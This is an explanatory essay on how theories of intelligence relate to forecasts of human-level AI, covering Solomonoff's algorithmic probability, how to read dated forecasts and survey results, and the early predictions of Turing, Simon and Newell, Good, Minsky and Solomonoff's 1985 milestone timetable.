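# Theories of intelligence and forecasts of when machines will match it

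## What a theory of intelligence could tell a forecaster

People have published forecasts of when machines will match human intelligence since 1950, almost as long as computers have existed. The target is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks, though nearly every forecaster has defined it slightly differently. Some forecasters reasoned from computing power or measured trends, some asked experts, and a few started from a theory of what intelligence is.

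The American researcher Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009) is the clearest example of a forecaster with a theory. He was one of about ten people at the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. He published a mathematical theory of learning from data in 1960 and a timetable for machine intelligence in 1985. It is hard to tell whether the theory improved the timetable, and the answer depends on what sort of theory it was.

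### Three things that pass for theory

A *theory of the ideal* is a mathematical account of what a perfect learner or agent would do with unlimited computation. Solomonoff's theory is one example.

A *theory of the method* explains why a learning technique that people use works, and how well. Classical learning theory is the standard example. Suppose a program searches a list of 1,000 candidate rules and picks one that fits every example it has seen. About 100 randomly drawn examples are enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the chosen rule will err on fewer than one new case in ten. Such guarantees work well for simple systems. But Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that neural networks, the technique behind current AI, generalise to new cases better than the classical guarantees can explain.

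An *empirical law* is a regularity fitted to measurements. It lets people predict something without explaining it. Decades before anyone had a theory of gravitation, Kepler could work out where Mars would be. The example in AI is the scaling law, which relates a model's prediction error to its size, its data and its compute (the amount of calculation used, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP). Nobody yet knows why these curves have the slopes they do.

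Of the three, the empirical law is the easiest to use for predicting dates. If compute grows at a known rate, a forecaster can use a scaling law to estimate prediction error for each coming year, but still has to guess what level of error corresponds to doing a person's job. A theory of the ideal is much harder to connect to dates.

### Algorithmic probability, step by step

Solomonoff wanted to know how to predict the next symbol in a sequence. The ordinary rules of probability can do this, but only if someone assigns a starting probability to every possible sequence before seeing any data. Nobody had a principled way to choose those starting probabilities, and Solomonoff proposed getting them from a computer. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, present his proposal in the tidier form that later mathematicians worked out.

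A universal computer can imitate any other computer once it has the right program. If someone feeds it the results of repeated coin flips, 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the bits will usually be nonsense, but occasionally they will form a program that prints something. The algorithmic probability of a sequence *x* is the chance that the computer's output begins with *x*.

A particular program *p* that is ℓ(*p*) bits long turns up with probability 2 to the power −ℓ(*p*), because every one of its bits has to come up right. Many programs print the same sequence, so their chances add. To avoid counting anything twice, the sum leaves out any program that merely extends another one already in it:

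$$M(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Each program in the sum is a hypothesis about how the sequence came about. Short programs get most of the weight, which is Occam's razor, and every program that fits the data is kept, a principle that Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007) trace to Epicurus in *Algorithmic probability*. Their example is a string of one hundred 1s. A fair coin produces it with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, the same as any other string of that length, yet anyone who saw it would suspect a simple mechanism. The formula also gives a simple mechanism a large weight, because a very short program prints a hundred 1s.

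Each extra bit in a program's length halves its weight. Suppose a 10-bit program prints one pattern, and another pattern of equal length needs a 20-bit program. Ignoring all other programs, the weights are 1/1,024 and 1/1,048,576, so the simpler pattern is 1,024 times as probable.

Prediction works the same way. The probability that *y* follows *x* is *M*(*xy*) divided by *M*(*x*). Suppose two programs, again of 10 and 20 bits, both fit everything seen so far but disagree about the next symbol. The shorter program's guess gets a probability of 1,024/1,025, or 99.9%. If that guess is wrong, the shorter program drops out and the 20-bit one gets all the weight. The theory learns only in this way, which is enough to learn any computable pattern.

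Program lengths, however, depend on the computer. If a machine's instruction set added 10 bits to the first pattern's program, the 1,024 to 1 advantage would disappear. Solomonoff partly answered this objection. One universal computer can imitate another using a translating program of fixed length, so the disagreement between two machines is limited, and enough data will outweigh it. With little data, the choice of machine still matters.

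The main result in the theory's favour is a theorem that Solomonoff published in 1978. It applies to data generated by any computable random process, and it limits the expected squared difference between the algorithmic prediction and the true probability, summed over an endless sequence. The total never exceeds *K* × (ln 2)/2, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the process. This limit is about 3.5 for a process that takes 10 bits to describe and about 347 for one that takes 1,000 bits. AIXI, the ideal agent that Marcus Hutter later defined, extends the prediction rule to choosing actions.

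### Why nobody can compute it

Calculating *M*(*x*) exactly requires knowing every program that prints *x*. A program that has printed nothing after a billion steps may be stuck in a loop, or it may be about to print *x*, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which. The best anyone can do is run programs in parallel and add each one to the sum as it succeeds. The running total rises towards the true value, but there is no way to know how much is still missing. Predictions are even harder to estimate, because each is one such total divided by another, so the estimate can move either up or down.

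In *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for a 1985 workshop, Solomonoff argued that this defect comes with the theory's greatest merit, its completeness. His slogan on the subject, recorded in Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026), was "it's not a bug, it's a feature!" He called a method of prediction complete if it is sure to find any describable regularity in the data, given a reasonable sample. No computable method is complete, because for any predictor that a real computer can run, someone could write a program that runs the predictor and always prints the opposite of the bit it rates as more likely. The program's output follows a definite rule, but the predictor gets it wrong at every step.

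Solomonoff's method can only be approximated. In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (2003), he described the practical task as finding a set of programs with as much total weight as possible in the time available, without ever being sure that the set is the best one. That is a sensible engineering goal, but the theorem's guarantee does not automatically apply to the resulting system.

The theorem limits errors over a run of observations, but it contains no term for processor speed, memory or money. A forecaster who understood it perfectly in 1978 could not have worked out from it whether a useful approximation would take ten years to build or two hundred.

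### How to read a dated forecast

A date such as "2040" is usually one number taken from a spread of probabilities, and it matters which number. Suppose a forecaster believes the following:

| Years from now | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of arrival | 5% | 20% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 10% | 5% |

The mode, the most likely date, is 2 years away. The median, the date by which arrival is at least as likely as not, is 5 years away. The mean, which weights every date by its probability, is nearly 18 years away. The 90% interval, which leaves out 5% of the probability at each end, runs from 2 years to 40. All four accurately summarize the same opinion. If the forecaster moves the last 5% from 150 years to 1,000, the mean rises to 60 and the other three don't change.

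Answers to real surveys are skewed in the same way. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked several groups for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing. Among respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI scientists, the median answer was 2050 and the mean 2072. Respondents could give any year up to 5000 but none in the past, so a few distant answers pulled the mean later. They could also answer "never", which can't be averaged with years. For both reasons, medians are safer to compare than means.

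Readers can also mistake a forecast's mode for its median. *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median to 2028 by the time the scenario appeared, and the team kept 2027 partly because it was still his modal year. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), his co-author Eli Lifland similarly says the team saw the scenario's timing as close to the most likely, which is a weaker claim than expecting it. A reader who takes 2027 for the median will judge the forecast wrong a year too soon.

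The width of the interval is also part of a forecast. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the evidence in 2016 for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, gave a 70% interval of roughly 10 to 120 years. A forecast that wide is hard to prove wrong and nearly as hard to use for planning.

### The definition moves the date

Muehlhauser also showed how many details a definition of human-level AI must specify. His requires a machine that can equal the median paid worker in 95% of occupations, after at most six months' training, at up to 10,000 times the human's cost. Someone worried about jobs might require 70% of occupations at human cost. Someone worried about losing control of AI might choose a few occupations, such as AI research and computer security, and require the skill of the top tenth of workers at any cost. Each definition implies a different arrival date, and many published forecasts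 do not specify these details.

Forecasts can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked AI researchers about two milestones. The first was high-level machine intelligence, which an earlier survey in the series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second was full automation of labour, the point when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of reaching the first by 2047 and the second by 2116.

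That gap of about seventy years is odd, because the two definitions hardly differ. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply can presumably do every occupation too. The 2017 survey also found a large gap in the same direction. The most likely explanation is that many respondents had no settled date in mind and formed one partly in response to the question.

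Other forecasts differ because they date different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes when a capability first exists, when it is used in ordinary products and workflows, and when it visibly affects the economy. In American manufacturing, productivity gains lagged the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades. A computer scientist who says 2030 for the capability and an economist who says 2045 for its economic effect may therefore not disagree.

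Some recent forecasters have responded by choosing narrower targets. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when the "Automated Coder" will arrive, defined as the point at which an AGI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in that update. Because the definition stayed the same, the shift of a year and a half reflects new evidence.

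### The ingredient that arrives last

Suppose a human-level machine needs two things, enough hardware and the right ideas, followed by some years of building. Then:

arrival = the later of (hardware date, ideas date) + building time

The date depends only on when the last ingredient arrives. The figures below are made up, and all of them assume five years of building.

| Case | Hardware | Ideas | Arrival |
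|---|---|---|---|
| Starting forecast | 2030 | 2045 | 2050 |
| Hardware ten years sooner | 2020 | 2045 | 2050 |
| Hardware ten years later | 2040 | 2045 | 2050 |
| Ideas ten years sooner | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
| Ideas twenty years sooner | 2030 | 2025 | 2035 |

In this example, good or bad news about hardware doesn't change the forecast as long as hardware still arrives before the ideas. News about ideas can change it a great deal, but the second ten-year gain in the last row brings the forecast forward by only five years because hardware has become the bottleneck.

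The rule needs care when the forecaster is unsure which ingredient will be late. If the ideas date stays at 2045 and hardware has even odds of being ready in 2030 or 2055, arrival is equally likely in 2050 or 2060. Moving the early hardware date from 2030 to 2025 still wouldn't change the forecast, but learning for certain that hardware won't be late would, because it rules out 2060.

A more basic objection, in Muehlhauser's review, is that the ingredients can substitute for each other. Good algorithms make up for weak hardware, and a great deal of computation makes up for crude algorithms. Where that holds, there is no fixed date at which either will be sufficient, because how much is needed of one depends on the other. The model still helps to locate a disagreement. Most of the AI scientists Muehlhauser had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck, and anyone who agrees should give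 most charts of processor speed little weight.

### Where theory enters the calculation

The formula includes an ideas date, when builders have a method that works, but no date for understanding *why* it works. How much a forecaster should care about theory depends on how those two dates are related, and there are three main possibilities.

Researchers may need a theory of intelligence before they can find a method for building machines that match it. If so, an unsolved theoretical problem would be a reason to push the forecast later, and a solution would be major news.

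A theory of intelligence may do no more than describe perfect performance, which builders then approach by whatever means they have. This is roughly how Gács and Vitányi treat Solomonoff's formula, which in their words "can serve only as an ideal embodiment" of principles for practical prediction. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, go a little further and suggest that any useful computable method of induction arguably approximates Solomonoff's. Even if they are right, someone could invent such a method without having heard of Solomonoff's, so the date of the theory would still be no guide to when the machine will arrive.

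Theory may instead come after the invention, as thermodynamics came after the steam engine. Simon and colleagues think deep learning is following this pattern, since engineers found its methods largely by trial and error and use little theory in their daily work. In that case, a forecaster who waited for the theory would be late. Such theory can still affect when machines match human intelligence by changing how long they take to build. Their paper gives the example of theoretical work that lets engineers tune a small model and carry the settings over to a large one.

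To find out which of these happened, it helps to put the same three questions to every historical case:

1. Did the theory or the working system come first?
2. Did the people who built the system use the theory?
3. Would knowing the state of the theory have improved the forecast?

A theory can be in print for decades while engineers reach the same result another way, so answering the second question takes evidence about what the builders read and did, as well as the order of events. The third question is counterfactual. A fair answer uses only what a well-read person could have known on the day of the forecast, without hindsight about which theories mattered, and judges whether that knowledge would have moved the median closer to the eventual date or justified a narrower interval. Where people still dispute whether the final milestone has arrived, we can fairly score only the stages before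 it.

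## Turing, Simon and Minsky: dates given without a theory, 1950 to 1970

A few researchers made nearly all the famous early forecasts of machine intelligence, and most of their dates passed long ago. Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and I. J. Good thought they had the beginnings of a theory of intelligence, but they did not use it to derive their dates. Alan Turing and Marvin Minsky offered no such theory to support theirs.

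### Turing's fifty years

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer with about 10⁹ bits of storage would play well enough that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. Random guessing would be right half the time, so a machine could meet this standard even if interrogators did better than chance.

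Turing based the storage figure on a rough comparison with the brain, whose estimated capacity ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He favoured the low end, supposed that the higher kinds of thinking used only a small part of that capacity, and said he would be surprised if the imitation game needed more than 10⁹. Machines with 10⁷ were already practicable, so storage had to grow a hundredfold in fifty years. He thought existing machines were probably fast enough.

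That left the programming. Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that about sixty people could do the job:

60 people × 1,000 digits × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits

This would just fill the store if nobody took a day off and, in Turing's words, "nothing went into the wastepaper basket". The calculation gives no reason to expect the machine in 2000, because the fifty years are one of its inputs. The same work would take six hundred people five years, or six people five hundred years. The calculation also assumes that the programmers know what to write. Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature".

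Turing wanted a faster method, and suggested writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, which would keep the program short. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, alter it and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution but expected it to be faster, because an experimenter who could trace a weakness to its cause would not have to wait for a lucky mutation.

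Some of the teaching would consist of rewards, which would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and punishments, which would make it less likely to. Turing saw that this would be slow, because the amount of information the pupil received couldn't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. The teacher would also need to give instructions in some language. Turing had already taught one such machine a few things, but his methods were too unorthodox for him to call the experiment a success.

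The child machine was a better idea than the sixty programmers, but it made the date even harder to estimate, because nobody could say how many child machines an experimenter would have to try.

In 2000 no computer could play the game to Turing's standard. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled 33% of the judges at an event in 2014, but it posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, whose age and shaky English excused its mistakes. A convincing result came in 2025, when Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego had interrogators chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a human persona, the interrogators took it for the human 73% of the time. The interrogators were therefore right in 27% of cases, far below Turing's limit of 70%.

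Turing's date was about 25 years too early, and his storage estimate seems to have been much further off. Meta's Llama 3.1, which also passed for human in more than half of its games, has 405 billion parameters. At sixteen bits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, some 6,500 times the 10⁹ bits he predicted, though a smaller model might also have passed.

These systems resemble the child machine more than the hand-written program. Engineers write a fairly short learning program, and the system acquires most of its abilities from text and feedback. Turing's definition of a machine even allowed for one whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how it worked, because their method was largely experimental. He was therefore prepared for a working system to come before the theory. A reader in 1950 would have found almost no theory of learning machines, which would have been a good reason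 to put a wide interval around 2000 but would not have suggested a better date.

### The Dartmouth conjecture

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), who founded the field, planned a two-month study by ten people. They started from the conjecture that people could, in principle, describe each part of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. On this view, researchers would describe an ability exactly and then program it.

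The conjecture is about what is possible in principle, so it implies no date, and the four proposers gave none for human-level intelligence. They thought that computers in 1955 might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but that the greater obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". Turing had come to much the same view five years earlier.

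Their agenda included a theory of the size of a calculation, which turned out to matter a great deal for forecasting. If a machine can check whether a proposed answer is right, it can solve a problem by trying every answer, but there are often far too many to try. McCarthy and Claude Shannon had partial results on how to measure this difficulty, but nobody had a general theory.

The participants in the 1956 Dartmouth meeting shared a belief that computers could perform intelligent tasks, but they did not agree on a general theory of the field or on a theory of learning. They came at different times and mostly worked on their own projects. Solomonoff, for example, hoped to persuade the others that machine learning was important. Without an agreed theory, forecasters over the next fifteen years relied mostly on what a few early programs could do.

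### Simon and Newell's ten years

The most impressive of those programs was the Logic Theorist, which Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw wrote to prove theorems in elementary logic. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) is the published version of an address that Simon gave to an operations research society in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. In it, he made four predictions about what would happen within ten years.

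| Prediction for 1967 | Evidence offered in 1957 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Several programs knew the rudiments of chess | IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | The Logic Theorist found proofs of theorems | A program solved the Robbins problem in 1996; AI systems proved famous open problems in 2026 |
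| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | The ILLIAC computer composed counterpoint that one judge found interesting | No agreed date |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of programs, or of statements about programs | Researchers used the Logic Theorist to predict how people solve problems | Computer models became influential, but most theories did not take this form |

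Some of these are hard to score. Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, pointed out that Deep Blue's match was not for an official title, although few people doubted that Kasparov was the best human player. He also doubted whether the Robbins result fully counted. The program did solve the algebra problem, which had been open since the 1930s, but a human mathematician had posed it. The results of 2026 are clearly important. However, the strictest reading requires the computer to come up with the theorem as well as the proof, and a forecaster could still argue about which parts the computer thought of.

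Simon and Newell believed they had the beginnings of a theory as well as a few promising programs. They distinguished well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by known techniques, from ill-structured ones, such as drafting a company's sick-leave policy. Most important decisions are ill-structured. Simon told his audience that researchers now had "the elements of a theory of heuristic (as contrasted with algorithmic) problem solving", according to extracts reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). A heuristic is a rule of thumb that shortens a search without guaranteeing an answer. Simon also warned that successful examples were "still very few".

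This early attempt at a theory of the method came after the program. It described how a machine or a person might approach a problem, but not how much harder the work becomes as problems grow, and the ten-year dates depended on that.

A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead one move by each side means considering 35 × 35, or about 1,200, continuations. Two moves by each side give about 1.5 million, and four give more than 2 trillion. A computer that examines every line must be roughly 1,200 times faster to search one full move further in the same time. Shannon had published similar arithmetic in 1950, so a well-read listener could have known it. Simon would have answered that heuristics let a player ignore nearly all the possibilities, as human masters do. That was a reasonable hope, but nobody had a theory that predicted how quickly programmers would find good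 enough heuristics.

Deep Blue won largely by speed, examining about 200 million positions a second. Its builders also used a great deal of chess knowledge, but they did not win by imitating the selective search of a human master. The 2026 proofs came from systems that had learned from data, a very different method from the hand-written rules of 1957. For chess at least, attention to the missing theory would have given a forecaster a reason to doubt that success on small problems would carry over to large ones in ten years.

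Some people doubted it at once. The mathematician Richard Bellman began his published reply, *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, by mockingly advising would-be prophets never to make negative predictions. Simon had also said that machines now existed "that think, that learn and that create", and Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that Bellman thought it irresponsible to use such words of machines without carefully defining them. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, summed up his charges as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and answered them one by one. Bellman had a point about the words, since checking a forecast requires knowing what would count as creating something.

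Simon never took the predictions back. In 1998 the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport emailed him to ask for the source of the chess prediction. Simon replied in the exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, that the four predictions were "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that he would make them again for the same reasons. They have held up fairly well as a list of things that computers would eventually do, but the dates were wrong, since chess took forty years instead of ten.

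According to the *Timeline of AI timelines*, Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do". This prediction was far broader than the first four, which still had two years to run and had not come true. In 1985 machines were nowhere near that ability.

### Good's brain theory

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, took the idea of a theory more seriously than anyone else in this group, but his first date had little to do with one. Good (1962) argued in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times as much, and a baby Newton only slightly more. People could educate that machine and ask it to design a better one. His guess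 for the date of all this, "for what it is worth", was 1978.

I. J. Good soon became more cautious. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which he completed in 1964 and published in 1965, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century. Such a machine could design still better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion".

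Good wrote that designing the machine would require a better understanding of the brain, thought, or both. He started from the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that when neurons repeatedly fire together, they become linked into an assembly and act as a unit. Good added smaller groups, which he called subassemblies, and supposed that different assemblies could share them. After an assembly stops firing, some of its subassemblies stay active for a while and make it easier to set off other assemblies that contain them. In this way, one thought brings another to mind.

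Good also proposed a learning rule for a network of artificial neurons. Each connection would have one of a fixed set of strengths. A connection that had helped to produce a successful result would have a small chance of moving up a step, and one that had gone unused for some time would have a small chance of moving down. With larger chances, the strengths would change too quickly for the machine to be useful. He believed that a large enough network could learn the meanings of words through reward and punishment, much as a child does, without its designers first solving every problem about meaning.

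Good expected the machine to be a very large artificial neural network, running on highly parallel hardware and very skilled with language. Current systems fit that description, except that they don't use the tiny radio transmitters he suggested for connecting the neurons. His date had a weaker basis. He admitted that a thorough quantitative version of his theory would be difficult to produce, and without one he could not calculate how large the network had to be or how long it would take to train.

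Good was too optimistic even about computer speed, which seemed the easy part to predict. He was sure that large computers would run at a billion pulses a second by 1980, but they reached that speed only around 2000. His theory was clear enough to suggest a promising design but too vague to justify much confidence in any particular decade, and he could have taken that as a warning.

### What Minsky predicted

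Minsky's quotations are now the best remembered. In his textbook *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines*, he wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". AGIRecord's *minsky-1967*, an entry in an online tracker of AI predictions, quotes this and takes a generation to be thirty years, which gives 1997. There was no general machine intelligence in 1997, though "substantially solved" is vague enough that one could dispute whether the forecast failed.

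The book is about the theory of computation, which covers what different kinds of machine can and cannot do. That theory was already well developed in 1967, but like Solomonoff's formula, it did not help forecasters predict dates.

Three years later, a *Life* magazine article about a robot called Shakey gave a much earlier date (Darrach, 1970). It quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "from three to eight years". The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Minsky later maintained that the magazine had misquoted him, and the quotation does fit badly with his own book, which had allowed a generation. The book is better evidence of what he expected than the magazine.

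### Counting the failures

Quotations like these have given early AI its reputation for absurd optimism. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tried to replace the anecdotes with statistics. They used 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950, that two researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected from the literature. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for human-level AI.

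To compare the predictions, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He took the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the 50% year if the forecaster gave one. If someone dated only a partial AI or a superintelligent one, he used that date without adjusting it. The procedure is sensible, but it involves some large judgement calls. For example, Good's "within the twentieth century" could be a range from 1964 to 2000, with a midpoint of 1982, or a deadline of 2000, which is eighteen years later.

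Armstrong and Sotala found that gaps of fifty years between expert predictions were common. Yet just over a third of all the predictions in their sample put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years after the time of writing, including 21 of the 62 that they classed as expert and 13 of the 33 others. They suggested that forecasters choose this range because someone who says twenty years gets credit for working on something important and will probably have retired before anyone can check.

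They also tested the popular theory that researchers predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. The data did not support it. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of it.

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted result was that experts and non-experts gave almost the same spread of dates. In 2016 Katja Grace, who also led the large surveys of AI researchers, reported that this comparison rested on an error in how they had constructed and read their spreadsheet, and they agreed. The correction doesn't affect the clustering across the whole sample, which doesn't depend on who counted as an expert.

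Armstrong and Sotala also compared the fifteen predictions that had already failed by 2012 with the rest. The waiting times in the two groups were similar, which they took as a sign that recent forecasts might suffer from the same faults as the failed ones. But a prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had already come, so the fifteen could not include any recent long-range forecasts. Similar waiting times also can't show that a forecast made in 2010 is as badly informed as one made in 1960.

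Their reason for expecting experts to do badly is more persuasive than the graphs. People learn to judge well when they face the same sort of task repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Someone forecasting human-level AI has neither advantage. Armstrong and Sotala added that people are fairly good at estimating how long hard work will take and poor at estimating when someone will have a new idea. Turing's figure of sixty programmers was an estimate of hard work, so it would have been useful only if no new ideas had been necessary.

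### How many people believed it

Published predictions underrepresent researchers who thought human-level machines were a century away, because they had little reason to write an article giving a date. The best check on this bias is a poll that Donald Michie, a leading British AI researcher, conducted in about 1972. He asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field how many years it would take for computers to show intelligence at the adult human level.

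| Years | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | More than 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 0 | 1 | 17 | 19 | 25 |

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* reproduces these figures as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are more likely to be the number of people who gave each answer. If so, the median answer was fifty years, or about 2022. Only one person chose ten years or less, two years after *Life* had printed its forecast of three to eight. The 2023 survey of AI researchers implied a median wait of 24 years, and Sarma and colleagues note that the median date was thirteen years earlier than in the previous survey.

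The poll isn't conclusive evidence of what people believed in 1960, because Simon and Newell's deadline had passed by 1972 and that had probably made some respondents more cautious. Still, it fits Muehlhauser's conclusion from his 2016 review of the early forecasts. He found that the hype was real but came mostly from a few people, whom later writers quoted so often that their views came to represent the whole field.

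Opinion later became much less optimistic. In 2006, at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth meeting, the organisers asked the audience when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence, which was almost the wording of the original conjecture. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 said more than fifty years and another 50 said never.

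## Solomonoff's 1985 timetable: a general theory first, then the machine

By 1985 Ray Solomonoff had spent 25 years with a precise mathematical theory of learning, which earlier forecasters had lacked. His five-page essay for a management journal, *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), made nearly all of its timetable depend on a second theory, which nobody had yet found, rather than calculating a date from the first. The second theory would cover problem solving in general, and Solomonoff expected a machine with roughly human ability in several fields about eight to fifteen years after that theory appeared.

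### The milestones

Solomonoff divided the history of AI, past and future, into seven milestones.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| A | The 1956 Dartmouth meeting, already past |
| B | A general theory of problem solving, including the kinds people call creative or insightful |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself |
| D | A computer that can read almost any English text and absorb most of it in a form it can use to solve problems |
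| E | A machine with general problem-solving capacity near a human's, in the areas it was designed for |
| F | A machine with capacity near that of the whole computer science community |
| G | A machine with many times that capacity |

Milestone E is narrower than AGI. Solomonoff had in mind mathematics, science and industrial applications. Hall (2013), in *Further Reflections on the Timescale of AI*, quotes a later wish list in which Solomonoff said he wouldn't mind if such a machine failed to pass for a rock star, but hoped it would find cures for cancer and AIDS.

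He listed four things that the general theory, Milestone B, would have to cover:

1. learning, both from the data a machine receives and from its own experience of solving problems;
2. devising new concepts for solving problems, and testing them;
3. taking in information and storing it in a way that helps to solve problems;
4. methods for doing all this on existing computers, or designs for new ones.

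Algorithmic probability does not meet this description. Solomonoff had published both the formula and its main theorem by 1978, yet in 1985 he still put B in the future. The fourth requirement explains why, since no computer can calculate the formula exactly. So B had to be more than a theory of the ideal. It is less clear whether he wanted an explanation of why a method works or would have accepted a method that works without one, and any judgment of his timetable depends heavily on which he meant.

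### Why he thought theory was the bottleneck

Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost about ten million dollars in 1985 and that the price would halve every four years, falling to a few hundred thousand dollars by 2005. A large company could have afforded the machine even at the 1985 price, so on these figures the obstacle was knowing what to run on it. In an afterthought to the essay, he admitted that the ten million might be too low by a factor of 3 to 10. At his rate of improvement, that error would delay the hardware by six to thirteen years, but a long wait would still more likely be due to the lack of a theory.

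He also thought too few people were working on it. The commercial success of expert systems, programs that apply a large stock of facts and rules to a narrow field such as medical diagnosis, had "lured many bright graduate students away from general theory". Solomonoff spent most of his career outside universities and companies, working on an approach that used probability to represent uncertainty. Grace Solomonoff, his widow and biographer, describes a panel at a 1984 AI conference where everyone except Judea Pearl agreed that this approach was misguided or inadequate. Some speakers thought programs should not represent uncertainty with numbers at all.

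Solomonoff was right about expert systems, although his claim that his own neglected specialty was the bottleneck invites some suspicion. The University of New Hampshire's *lecture 27 history*, a timeline for students, dates the start of the second "AI winter" to 1989 and lists as reasons that expert systems were hard to maintain and that Japan's fifth-generation computer project failed. In his essay, Solomonoff had described that project as an attempt to put many expert systems on one very large, very fast computer.

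Solomonoff found two kinds of work promising. Some researchers used methods that he thought would generalise easily, though they were not aiming at a general theory. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko looked for useful rules of thumb and had succeeded in several fields, though Lenat could not get it to devise good ones for its own use. Gary Bradshaw, Pat Langley and Herbert Simon had written programs that rediscovered scientific laws from data. Others were working on general theory directly. Marvin Minsky was finishing *The Society of Mind*, which describes the brain as a large number of small problem solvers that work in parallel and seldom communicate. Solomonoff listed his own research on training sequences last.

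A training sequence is a course of lessons for a machine. Gács and Vitányi trace the idea to Solomonoff's work in 1956, and he explained the mature version in *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, which he finished in November 2009, just before he died. The machine solves a problem by generating candidate programs, most probable first, and testing each one. If a solution takes *T* seconds to test and the machine gives it probability *P*, the search takes about *T*/*P* seconds. For example, if *T* is a millionth of a second and *P* is 10⁻¹⁶, the search takes about 10¹⁰ seconds, which is more than 300 years.

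Now suppose the machine has already solved easier problems and has given short codes to the pieces of program that kept turning up. If the new solution then takes half as many bits to write, its probability rises to 10⁻⁸, and the search takes 100 seconds. Solomonoff called *T*/*P* the "conceptual jump size". The teacher's job is to arrange the problems so that no single step takes too long.

The design is attractive and in theory meets much of the list for Milestone B. But by 2009 Solomonoff had worked mainly on training sequences for elementary algebra. It was hard to design the lessons and to write an updating method that was fast and could recognise useful pieces of program.

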